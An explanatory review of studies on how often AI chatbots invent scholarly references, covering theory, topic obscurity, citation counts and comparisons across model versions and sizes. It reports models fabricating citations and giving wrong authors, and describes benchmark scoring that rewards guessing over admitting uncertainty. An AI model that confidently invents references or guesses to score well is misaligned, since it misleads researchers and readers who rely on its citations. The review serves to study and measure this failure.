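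Some parts of a reference are wrong much more often than others. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models write 108,000 references to computer-science papers from memory. Author lists were wrong most often. When the strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote 15 references at a time, it got 13% of the author lists right, compared with 39% of the journals or conferences and about 40% of the titles and years. It got 54% of the DOIs right, which is surprising if DOIs are hard to guess, but the checking method may partly explain this. It looked up the DOI first whenever the reference had one, so a valid DOI from a different paper could count as correct while the title counted as wrong.

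Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect errors from the model's internal activity as it processed each finished reference. A classifier trained on one field had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92 on that field, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection). Errors in different fields therefore show up differently in the model's internal activity, which fits the idea that the model recalls or guesses each field separately.

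Errors in different fields of a reference still tend to occur together. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites Ansari's analysis of 100 false references in papers accepted at a 2025 AI conference. All 100 had several wrong fields. But a reference with one wrong digit is less likely to attract suspicion, so this collection probably leaves out many milder errors.

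### Why models guess instead of declining

A model could leave a field blank or say that it has no reliable reference, but it often answers anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for this, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. In the second, post-training, developers adjust the resulting base model to make it more useful and accurate.

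Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a pattern. Their main example is birthdays, since knowing a hundred people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's. Dissertation titles are similar. In May 2025, they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title and a different year, and all were wrong.

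Suppose the training data contain *N* examples, each pairing a question with a response. Let *s* be the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by *N*. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If *s* is one fifth, about a fifth of future questions will concern facts that never came up in training. The model has no information about those facts. It could reply "I don't know", but training text usually gives an answer, and a base model that matches the statistics of its training text has to answer about as often.

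The resulting lower limit on the error rate is:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, which is roughly how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. The limit holds with a probability of at least 99%.

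With 100 million examples, 20% of them one-offs, and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. The same theorem shows that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum, with an error rate of at most about 20.1%. With only 100,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.33, so the formula gives a negative number and sets no minimum.

The theorem assumes that each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random and written in only one way, and that the training text contains no errors. It also assumes that users ask questions in the same proportions as those questions appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse, because real training text contains mistakes and people can state most facts in several ways.

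References fit these assumptions only partly. The suffix of a DOI is nearly arbitrary, but titles and journals follow patterns. A request for papers on asthma also has thousands of correct answers, so a model can pick a famous one. A highly cited paper is not a one-off, because it appears in the reference list of every paper that cites it. The theory therefore gives reason to expect more errors on obscure papers, but it does not predict what share of references a chatbot will invent.

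An earlier version of the theorem appeared in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which gives references to non-existent articles as its first example of the problem. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result in terms of missing mass, the total probability of the facts missing from the training text. Under that version's assumptions, a calibrated model's rate of false statements roughly equals the missing mass, as long as the training text is small compared with the number of possible statements it leaves out.

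False references are still not inevitable in a finished chatbot. A model that declined every question outside a fixed list would never invent anything, although it would be poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense. Post-training could teach a model to decline more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring of tests discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

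Under that scoring, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns none, so guessing is always better. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and deducting points for errors. With a 90% threshold, a wrong answer would lose nine points. The same guess would then average 0.3 − 0.7 × 9, or −6 points, so declining would be better. This argument about incentives doesn't show how much of the problem the scoring causes. Topaz and colleagues found that some newer models do decline often.

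### Do little-known topics get more invented references?

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction within mental health. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three disorders. Major depressive disorder is familiar to the public and has a very large literature. Binge eating disorder has a smaller one, and body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, has the smallest. For example, more than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder, and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder.

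Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write two reviews of each disorder, one general and one specialised, each in a new session. They asked for at least 20 peer-reviewed references, preferably from the past ten years. Their prompts were plain and supplied no sources, and they do not report whether web search was on. They looked up all 176 references and counted a reference as real if they found a publication with a closely matching title and authors.

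| Disorder | References | Fabricated | Real references with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 4 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

The abstract gives the last figure as 20 of 34 (59%), but the paper's table and results section support 10 of 34. The discussion also reports that 77 of the 141 real references contained errors, but 77 is the number without errors.

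The two less familiar disorders had almost the same fabrication rate, so the results don't show a steady rise as topics become more obscure. The three disorders differ more clearly in the share of references that were both real and free of errors, which was 60% for depression, 43% for binge eating disorder and 21% for body dysmorphic disorder.

The difference in fabrication rates between the disorders was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the test treated all 176 references as independent, even though they came from only six answers of about 29 references each. If the correlation between references in the same answer were just 0.1, the variance would be about 3.8 times as large and the p-value would rise to about 0.17. The study also compared only three disorders, which differ in more ways than how well known they are. Its results therefore support the prediction but don't prove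 it. The 2023 migraine study also supports the prediction, since GPT-3.5 invented a much smaller share of its references for well-established preventive drugs than for other drugs.

### How well do models recall individual papers?

A more direct test compares individual famous and obscure papers. For most models, nobody outside the companies that build them knows how often a paper appears in the training text, so researchers use the paper's citation count as a substitute.

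Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics, then looked up all 100 on Google Scholar. Fifteen references were correct, 68 pointed to real papers but had errors, and 17 were invented. Niimi used software to score how closely each reference to a real paper resembled the true record. The score rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (r = 0.75). Most references to papers with more than about 1,000 citations matched the record nearly word for word.

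The threshold of 1,000 citations is approximate. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026), a longer analysis of the same references, puts it at 1,248, the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect scores. It also lists serious errors for papers with far more citations. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong journal, year, volume, pages and last author for a paper with 12,218 citations. For another, with 19,612, it gave the correct authors but a title that seems to blend the paper's own title with that of a survey on the same subject. Fame can even cause this kind of error, because well-known papers with similar titles and authors are easy to mix up.

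In the longer analysis, titles and first authors in the 68 inaccurate references became more accurate at fairly low citation counts. Coauthors and journals were almost always wrong until about 1,000 citations, and volumes and pages remained unreliable even for famous papers. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count (r = 0.04).

The wording of the prompt may explain the wrong years better than Niimi's suggestion that the model estimates the year from when a topic was most active. The prompt asked for recent papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year. In all four of the errors that the analysis describes in full, GPT-4.1 gave 2023 for a paper published between 2020 and 2022.

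A more basic problem is that an invented paper has no citation count, so the correlation of 0.75 describes only errors in references to real papers. It isn't evidence that models invent fewer papers when the real ones are famous. Niimi also scored each reference 2 if correct, 1 if inaccurate and 0 if invented, then compared references above and below the median citation count. The average was 1.245 above the median and 0.725 below it. That comparison included all 100 references, so the 17 invented ones must have gone into one of the groups, presumably the low one. If so, leaving them out would raise the low group's average to about 1.09 and remove most of the difference.

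Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, avoided this problem by choosing real papers themselves. They sampled 9,108 papers from eight fields, including 1,230 in medicine, and spread the sample across 13 citation ranges. They gave each title and year to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without search, and asked who the authors were. They then combined the true list of names with the model's list, and their error rate is the share of distinct names that appear on only one of the two. If a paper has four authors and the model gives three names, two of them right, then three of the five distinct names appear on only one list, and the error rate is 60%.

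For papers with 0 to 2 citations, the error rate was above 98% in all three models. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Error rates fell as citation counts rose in every field. In medicine, the rank correlation between the two was −0.45 for GPT-4o and −0.52 for the other two models, among the strongest in the study. GPT-4o's average error rate in medicine was 91%, but famous papers count for far more in that average than they do in the real literature.

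Most of the 1.92 million papers from which Zhong and colleagues drew their sample are rarely cited. The median had seven citations, and 79% had fewer than 33. The table shows how slowly recall improves. Its second column averages the three models. The other columns are for GPT-4o and include two multiple-choice tests, with scores adjusted so that 0% matches guessing and 100% means every answer was right.

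| Citations | Share of names given that were wrong | GPT-4o recall score | Multiple choice, unrelated authors as wrong options | Multiple choice, one collaborator swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 98% | 1% | 79% | 53% |
| 17–32 | 94% | 3% | 93% | 66% |
| 129–256 | 86% | 8% | 98% | 79% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 58% | 27% | 98% | 87% |
| More than 4,096 | 24% | 65% | 100% | 95% |

More than half of the author names were still wrong for papers with 1,025 to 2,048 citations, the range in which Niimi found near-perfect references. Author lists are especially hard to get right, but the difference probably has more to do with how the papers were chosen. In Niimi's study, GPT-4.1 could pick any paper on the topic, and a model is most likely to pick one that it recalls well. Zhong and colleagues instead asked models about particular papers.

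Other studies confirm that models tend to cite famous papers when they aren't told which papers to cite. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Algaba and colleagues in which GPT-4o suggested 274,000 references from memory for 10,000 papers. Only 40% to 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field. In Naser's audit of ten models, the confirmed references had a median citation count of 359 to 1,133, depending on the model.

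This preference may explain why obscure topics lead to invented papers as well as wrong details. On a topic with many landmark papers, a chatbot can fill a list of 20 references with ones it recalls well. On a topic with only five landmark papers, it has to fill the other 15 places with papers it recalls poorly, repeat references, stop early or invent papers.

The author lists that models give also fit the guessing account. When a medical paper had a single author, the models gave 3.1 names on average, 2.9 of them wrong. In mathematics, where authors often work alone, the models gave 2.1. The models seem to have learned how many authors papers usually have in each field, and to use that pattern when they can't recall a paper's authors.

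### Is the information missing, or hard to retrieve?

The multiple-choice tests suggest that GPT-4o has absorbed more about obscure papers than it can write down. For papers with 0 to 2 citations, it almost never named the right authors unaided. But when it had to pick the right author list from four options, with the wrong ones drawn from other authors in the same field, it scored 79% after adjustment for guessing. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these errors mostly reflect a failure to retrieve information that the model has often at least partly absorbed.

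A model could pick the right list without knowing anything about the paper itself, by recognising that the people on one list study heart failure and those on the others study skin cancer. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, in which each wrong list kept the first author and replaced one of the others with someone who had worked with the first author on a different paper. The score for the most obscure papers fell to 53%, still well above chance.

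A model may be able to pass even the harder test without knowing the paper. Suppose the true authors are Adams, Baker, Chen and Diaz, and the three wrong lists replace Baker, Chen and Diaz respectively. Each true name then appears in at least three of the four lists, so a model could find the right list by choosing the most common name in each position. This would not work if every wrong list replaced the same author, or if the paper had only one author. The test shows that GPT-4o can use clues about an author team, but it probably overstates how much the model has stored about each paper.

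Zhong and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, after each had processed the question but before it wrote any of the answer. A simple statistical model based on that activity explained 62% of the variation in the logarithm of citation counts for Qwen and 59% for Mistral. The words of the title alone explained 13%. The two models' internal activity therefore contains information about how well known a paper is before they start to answer.

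This internal signal tracked the errors. In Qwen, the error rate was 99% for the tenth of papers that the signal marked as least known and 84% for the tenth it marked as best known. Zhong and colleagues also found some evidence that the link is causal. For each model, they took 50 papers whose authors it could usually name and shifted the model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with correct answers. The error rate rose from 10% to 70% in Qwen and from 36% to 82% in Mistral, more than after random shifts of the same size. Shifting towards that pattern did not help the models recall authors they had failed to name, so the finding does not offer a way to repair false references, but it suggests that developers could use the signal to make a model decline to answer or run a search when a paper is obscure.

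The instructions in the main experiment allowed only a list of names, so a model with no information had to guess. A chatbot that could say "I don't know" might produce far fewer false names for obscure papers.

### Evidence against the pattern, and the limits of citation counts

A study of ear, nose and throat medicine found much weaker support for the pattern. In *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) asked three versions each of ChatGPT and Gemini, including one of each with web search, for references on 25 guideline topics. They repeated every question on three consecutive days. In the abstract, they report that topics with higher citation counts had lower error rates, but in the results section the relationship was statistically significant only for ChatGPT-4.0, the oldest ChatGPT version tested.

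The design made a relationship hard to detect. Pastucha and colleagues built each question around a guideline paper with at least 100 citations, so the study included no obscure topics. With 25 topics, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.4 to be statistically significant. The correlation that Zhong and colleagues found in medicine was not much stronger than that, even across the full range of citation counts, and a narrower range normally weakens a correlation. The citation counts were also for the guideline behind each question, while the errors came from all the references in the answer. The study is therefore weak evidence against an effect of obscurity, but it does suggest that citation counts are of little use for comparing well-known topics.

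The link between citation counts and errors could also have several causes. Older papers have had more time to collect citations and to appear in training text, and papers published after a model's training data ends can't appear there at all. After Zhong and colleagues accounted for publication year, field, title length and number of authors, the odds of an error still fell by about a third with each doubling of the citation count. Field explained only about 2% of the remaining variation, which agrees with the finding that specialty is a poor predictor. The papers in their study all dated from 2019 or earlier, so the results can't show how models handle the newest research.

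The effect of free access is harder to separate from that of fame. Between 77% and 92% of the confirmed references in Naser's audit were to open-access works, depending on the model. Anyone can copy a free paper's full text into a training collection, and more researchers can read and cite it. The regression by Zhong and colleagues did not control for access, so some of the apparent effect of citations may come from free access.

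Citation count is also an imperfect guide to how often a paper appears in training text. Zhong and colleagues searched an open training collection for each paper's exact title and first author. The average number of matches rose from 0.02 for papers with 0 to 2 citations to 661 for those with more than 4,096. But in every citation range except the highest, at least half of the papers had no matches, so a few papers with very many matches raised the averages. The search also missed titles that were capitalised differently. Citation count seems to be a reasonable guide for large groups of papers, but a poor one for predicting whether a model will recall a particular paper.

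### Do models invent more references about poorer countries?

Naser reports that hallucination rates exceeded 80% when prompts referred to lower-income countries. This figure comes from a 2025 comparison of four models, in which the choice of model had the strongest association with the rate, followed by the country's income level and then the publication period. Naser credits the figure to Mugaanyi and colleagues, apparently by mistake. Linardon and colleagues describe the Mugaanyi study as a test of GPT-3.5 that compared the natural sciences with the humanities and found fabrication rates of 27.3% and 23.4%, respectively.

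The 80% figure is based on invalid DOIs, so it is not directly comparable with the fabrication rates in most medical studies. A real paper with a wrong DOI can count as fabricated, and in the mental health study, 38% of the real references that came with a DOI had a wrong one. A DOI check can also count an invented reference as real. Of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to invented references, 21 were valid but belonged to unrelated articles.

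Less research from poorer countries may reach the training text, which would fit the wider pattern. Some of their journals may also not register DOIs, in which case any DOI a model gives for their articles would be invented. The high rates are a reason to check references about these countries carefully, but they don't mean that 80% of the cited papers are invented.

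## Do newer and larger models invent fewer references?

Newer and larger models generally invent fewer references, but there are many exceptions. The evidence is stronger for size than for release date.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

In April 2023, Walters and Wilder gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 42 essay topics. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its 222 references, while GPT-4, released the month before, invented 18% of its 414. For journal articles alone, the rate fell from 73% to 18%. GPT-4 also cited more, averaging 9.9 references per paper compared with 5.3 for GPT-3.5. The topics were broad and suited a first-year university writing course. They included Brexit, the purpose of Stonehenge and the health effects of e-cigarettes. The models could cite any scholarly work on them.

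Chelli and colleagues set a narrower task three months later. They took 11 systematic reviews of trials on rotator cuff problems in the shoulder, gave each model the reviewers' criteria for selecting trials, and asked for trials that met them. The hallucination rate, which can include real papers cited with badly wrong details, was 39.6% for GPT-3.5 (55 of 139 references), 28.6% for GPT-4 (34 of 119) and 91% for Bard (95 of 104), the Google chatbot since renamed Gemini.

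The difference across the three chatbots was highly significant, but Bard accounts for most of it. The gap between the two GPT models alone has a p-value of about 0.06, even assuming all their references were independent. GPT-4 was also barely better at the task itself, naming 15 of the 109 trials in the original reviews, compared with 13 for GPT-3.5 and none for Bard. Bard ran on PaLM 2, which Google released after GPT-4, so a later release date did not predict better quality across companies.

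GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both trained on text up to September 2021, so GPT-4's advantage in these two studies did not come from more recent training data. Most later comparisons can't rule out that explanation.

### Twenty-six models on the same task

Topaz and colleagues ran a much wider comparison in April and July 2026, testing 26 models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published papers in ten areas, including cardiology, oncology and public health, and replaced one reference in each passage with a placeholder. They asked each model to supply the missing reference in full, with a PMID or DOI, from memory only. Repeated runs with two versions of the prompt produced 24,518 responses.

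Models invented a reference in 55.4% of responses. In another 30.9% they named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, and in 12.0% they named a real paper but gave no working identifier. They declined in the remaining 1.7%. Only 14.9% of responses gave the correct title, identifier, journal, year and authors.

The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of responses that were correct in every field, at 54.6%. That share was below 10% for 11 of the 26 models.

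The five models first released in 2026 did better on average than the rest. They invented references in 35.3% of responses (95% confidence interval 29.2% to 41.8%) and got every field right in 31.8%. The fabrication rate for the other 21 models works out at roughly 59% if each model counts equally.

The five 2026 models also differed greatly from one another. Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of all. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in more than three quarters of responses, so they can have invented references in at most about 24%. If the five models contributed similar numbers of responses, the other two must have averaged about 60% or more, no better than the older models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a rate of only 13.0%.

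### Passages with no original paper to recover

Of the 69 references that Topaz and colleagues removed, 50 were fabrications they had found in an earlier audit of published papers. They wanted to see whether the same text would prompt a model to invent a reference again. These passages had no original paper for a model to recover.

A model could still succeed on these passages, because the scoring accepted any real paper, whether or not it supported the text. But the passages are probably harder than average. In each one, an author, perhaps using a chatbot, had already cited a paper that did not exist. Some may concern subjects with little literature, and others may make claims that no paper supports. If no real title fits a sentence well, a language model may assign a higher probability to an invented title that fits closely than to a real one that fits badly.

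The other 19 passages had originally cited real papers and served as controls. The main results combine the two groups, so they don't show how much difference the fabricated references made. For example, if models invented references in 40% of their responses to the control passages, the rate for the other 50 must have been about 61% to give the overall figure. The researchers adjusted each model's results to the same mix of 50 and 19 passages, and their conclusions held. This makes the models easier to compare but doesn't show how they would perform on ordinary text.

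The 55.4% figure may therefore overestimate how often these models invent references in everyday medical writing. It also depends on the choice of models, several of which are small. Comparisons between models are more reliable, although some models were tested on fewer passages or fewer times per passage.

Topaz and colleagues found little sign that newer models learn invented references from recent papers and repeat them. When models invented a reference for one of these passages, it was usually different from the fabricated one in the published paper. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' titles had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the fabricated titles, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases.

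### Finding the paper but not its authors

Two models can be equally good at naming real papers and still differ greatly in how accurately they describe them. The table shows the five models for which Topaz and colleagues discuss this difference. The second column gives the share of all responses that named a real paper with a working identifier, and the third gives the share of those responses that listed the paper's authors correctly.

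| Model | Real paper with working identifier | Authors correct in those responses | All responses correct in every field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% | at most 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% | at most 10% |

The last two figures in the final column are upper limits calculated from the other columns.

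Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 found real papers almost equally often, but Opus 4.6 was nearly three times as likely to get the whole reference right. The confidence intervals for their author scores are far apart (68% to 88% for Opus 4.6 and 19% to 39% for Sonnet 4.5), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all the models, the journal was right in 97.1% of the references that led to a real paper and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. The wrong lists typically had the correct first author followed by invented coauthors.

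Part of the gap could come from the scoring rule. An author list counted as correct if every name the model gave matched the true author in that position, even if the list ended early with "et al." A model that shortens its lists therefore has fewer names to get right. If Opus 4.6 does this more often than Sonnet 4.5, some of its advantage comes from its citation style.

A reader who follows the identifier will reach the right paper despite the invented coauthors, but an author who pastes the reference into a manuscript will credit the work to the wrong people. A study that counted only invented references would miss this improvement from one model to another.

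### Does declining make a model more reliable?

Claude Opus 4.8 has a low fabrication rate partly because it declined 52.1% of the prompts, with the explanation that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details. It invented 21.3% of the references it did give.

A comparison with Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same series, suggests that Opus 4.8 was not very selective about when it declined. If Opus 4.8 had declined mainly when it would otherwise have invented something, we would expect far fewer of the references it did supply to be invented. But those references were not clearly more trustworthy than the ones from Opus 4.6, which declined less than 3% of the time and invented references in at most 22.4% of its responses.

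In 100 requests like these, Opus 4.6 would name a real paper at least 77 times and invent one at most 22 times. Opus 4.8 would name a real paper about 38 times, invent one about 10 times and decline about 52 times. Switching from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 would avoid up to 12 invented references but lose about 40 real ones.

That calculation probably underrates Opus 4.8. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the passages, so some of those 40 references may have been irrelevant. For the 50 passages whose original reference was fabricated, declining may often have been the most honest answer, but it scored lower than citing a real paper on the wrong subject.

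Declining seems to depend more on how a developer trains a model than on when the model came out. Apart from Opus 4.8, only Claude Haiku 4.5 declined often, in 14.9% of responses. Every other model declined in fewer than 3% of responses, including GPT-5.5, which came out around the same time as Opus 4.8.

### Newer versions and larger siblings

Naser compared models within the same family, which removes some of the differences between developers. The ten models came from six developers and answered the same requests on 25 or 26 topics in each of the four academic fields. When the models had to answer from memory, Naser asked for at least eight papers and told them to cite only papers they were confident existed. The study covered only small and mid-sized models, and none that specialise in reasoning.

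The table shows the hallucination rate in each comparison, at both the strict cut-off for matching a real paper and the looser one.

| Comparison | Models | Strict cut-off | Looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older to newer, OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini | 45.3% to 11.4% | 16.7% to 9.3% |
| Older to newer, Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 | 48.8% to 56.8% | 19.2% to 22.8% |
| Smaller to larger, Meta | Llama 4 Scout to Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4% to 33.5% | 18.0% to 11.8% |
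| Smaller to larger, OpenAI | GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini | 23.3% to 11.4% | 17.8% to 9.3% |

Each change goes in the same direction at both cut-offs but differs in size. OpenAI's improvement from one version to the next shrinks from 34 percentage points at one cut-off to 7 at the other, and Anthropic's decline shrinks from 8 points to less than 4.

The rates may also mix two different tasks. Naser asked the models for papers from memory, but also gave them lists of candidate papers and told them to choose five. The paper presents its results as a measure of memory alone. However, the two kinds of memory request produced hallucination rates of 74.1% and 55.0%, which can't average to the 41.7% rate for all ten models combined. The overall figures must include other references, most likely ones the models copied from the lists.

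This matters most for GPT-5-mini, which gave 3,555 references, fewer than half of GPT-4o-mini's 7,824. If GPT-5-mini chose five papers from each list as instructed but offered few from memory, copied references would make up a much larger share of its total, and part of its improvement would come from the mix of tasks. The two Haiku models gave more similar totals (7,745 and 6,834), so this problem probably affects their comparison less.

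Naser offers several possible reasons for the worse result from Haiku 4.5, but the study's data can't show which of them apply. Anthropic may have trained the model to be cautious in ways that did not carry over to references, may have removed academic material from the training data, or may not have tested citation accuracy.

The instructions may also have played a part, because a request for at least eight papers leaves a model little room to decline. Haiku 4.5 was one of only two models that often declined in the test by Topaz and colleagues. It also often declined in a general knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Earlier in 2026, it gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, to 25% of the questions it didn't get right, which was one of the lowest rates.

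The evidence on size is more consistent. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that store what it learned in training. Topaz and colleagues found that, for every developer with more than one model size, the smallest model had the lowest share of references that led to a real paper. The share was 13.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.6% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 2.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Among three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, it rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters to 12.9% at 235 billion.

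Models of different sizes in one family are usually released around the same time and share much of their training data, so newer data is less likely to explain the gaps between them than the gaps between old and new versions. A larger model may retain more of the rare details in its training text that smaller models have to guess. Size is still a poor guide across families. References from Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters led to a real paper about a third as often as those from Maverick, and developers don't publish the size of most commercial models.

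### Open and closed models

In Naser's audit, open models, whose parameters anyone can download, hallucinated references about as often as closed models, whose parameters are private. The combined hallucination rate was 41.3% for the five open models and 42.3% for the five closed ones. Weighting each model equally, instead of each reference, gives averages of about 41% and 37%. Both gaps are small compared with the differences within each group, which ran from 28.9% to 49.4% among the open models and from 11.4% to 56.8% among the closed ones.

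Topaz and colleagues also found no clear divide between open and closed models. The open model DeepSeek-R1 invented references in 33.6% of responses, a lower rate than 10 of the 15 closed models. OpenAI's two open models, from its gpt-oss series, did so in 78.6% and 89.2% of responses. Many open models are small because people want to run them on their own computers, so a poor result from an open model may reflect its size.

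### What comparisons between versions can show

A new version of a model usually differs from the old one in several ways at once, which may include its size, training cutoff, post-training and how readily it declines to answer. Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better recall from more recent training data. Many of their passages probably come from papers written after chatbots became common, and the training data of a model from early 2023 could not have included the latest research on those subjects. It would be fairer to test old and new models' recall only on papers published before the older model's training cutoff, as Chelli and colleagues did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

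Rates from separate studies are even less suitable for judging progress. GPT-4 invented 18% of its references on undergraduate essay topics in 2023, and GPT-5.3 invented 27% in the neurocritical care study of March 2026. The task in the later study was much harder because it required recent papers on ten specialised subjects, so the higher rate doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

Models can also rank differently on different tests. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study by Shin and colleagues in which models wrote cardiology reviews with web search on. About 29% of the references from Claude Opus 4.8 had problems, compared with 11.5% for GPT-5.5. Most of the problems were wrong identifiers, not invented papers, so the study does not contradict Opus 4.8's low fabrication rate. But someone who chose Opus 4.8 for that rate would still have received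 more faulty references than with GPT-5.5.

Commercial chatbots also change in ways unrelated to recall. *From Hallucination to Precision* (2026) describes a test of eight AI tools with the same five medical prompts in November 2024 and January 2026. In the first round, ChatGPT and Claude gave no genuine references for some prompts. In the second, all of ChatGPT's references were accurate, but it may well have searched the web only in that round. Elicit and SciSpace, two tools built to search academic papers, were nearly perfect from the start, which suggests that search can produce such results without any improvement in the model's memory. Five prompts are also too few to show that ChatGPT no longer makes errors.

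Even a model's name may not identify what a study tested. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced the default models in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). Paying users received an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, kept the July version. A study that reports only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to either version. Researchers also need to record the date, the product and the search setting.

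Publication dates can also mislead readers about how new the tested models are. Güneş, Cesur and Çamur (2026) found in *Evaluating the reference accuracy of large language models in radiology* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave highly accurate references, while the other models they tested often invented them. The journal received their paper in October 2024, so the models were about two years old when the 2026 issue came out.

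Pastucha and colleagues' study of ear, nose and throat medicine is one of the few to test older and newer versions from two companies with the same prompts. It compared ChatGPT-4.0 with 4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 2.5 Pro. The newer versions were generally more accurate, but not consistently. Answers also varied so much from day to day that a comparison based on a single day could have given a different result.

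### The models of late 2026

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have counted invented medical references from the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 families. The newest model that Topaz and colleagues tested came out in May 2026.

Developers publish figures on factual errors, but these don't cover references. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it measured the share of claims that were incorrect in ChatGPT conversations with web browsing on. The share was 4.5% for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, compared with 12.7% for the earlier reasoning model o3. The standard versions improved less, from 12.9% with GPT-4o to 9.6% with GPT-5. These percentages don't measure how often the models invent references, because an answer can make only accurate claims and still attach an invented reference to one of them.

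According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. It also scores higher on a test of answers for clinicians (64.7 against 60.5 out of 100). In a test more relevant to references, OpenAI gave both models tasks that would normally need a web search but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did. Mentioning it at least warns the user that any references come from memory.

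Models are also improving on general tests of recall. Claude Fable 5.1 now has the highest share of correct answers, 68%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a set of factual questions from several fields. Earlier in 2026 the highest was 56%, from a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. Models that recall more facts would probably recall more references too, but a general test can be a poor predictor of how well a particular model recalls references.

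For example, karozieminski's *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* called GPT-5.5 the worst choice among the leading models for citation work because its hallucination rate on that test was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. But that rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so it measures how readily the model guesses, not how much it knows. When Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models for references, the ones GPT-5.5 gave led to a real paper almost as often as those from the best model.

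## Does the wording of the request change the rate?

Asking only for recent papers has the clearest effect, making results worse in all 14 models that two studies tested. The evidence on broad versus narrow questions, citation styles and long lists is thinner or conflicting. Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of whether telling a chatbot not to invent medical references helps.

### Recent or classic papers

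Naser gave ten models two versions of each memory-only request. One asked for the "most important and influential papers" on a topic, and the other for key papers behind recent advances from 2020 to 2025. At the strict cut-off, the hallucination rate was 55.0% for the first version and 74.1% for the second. Every model hallucinated more on recent papers, by 12 percentage points (GPT-5-mini) to 24 points (Llama 4 Scout).

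Both rates are well above the audit's overall 41.7%, which probably also counts references copied from the supplied lists. If a model gave eight references from memory for every five it copied, and all the copied ones matched real papers, the overall rate would be about 40%. The two higher rates are therefore a better estimate of how often these models invent references when asked for papers with search off, although the strict cut-off inflates them.

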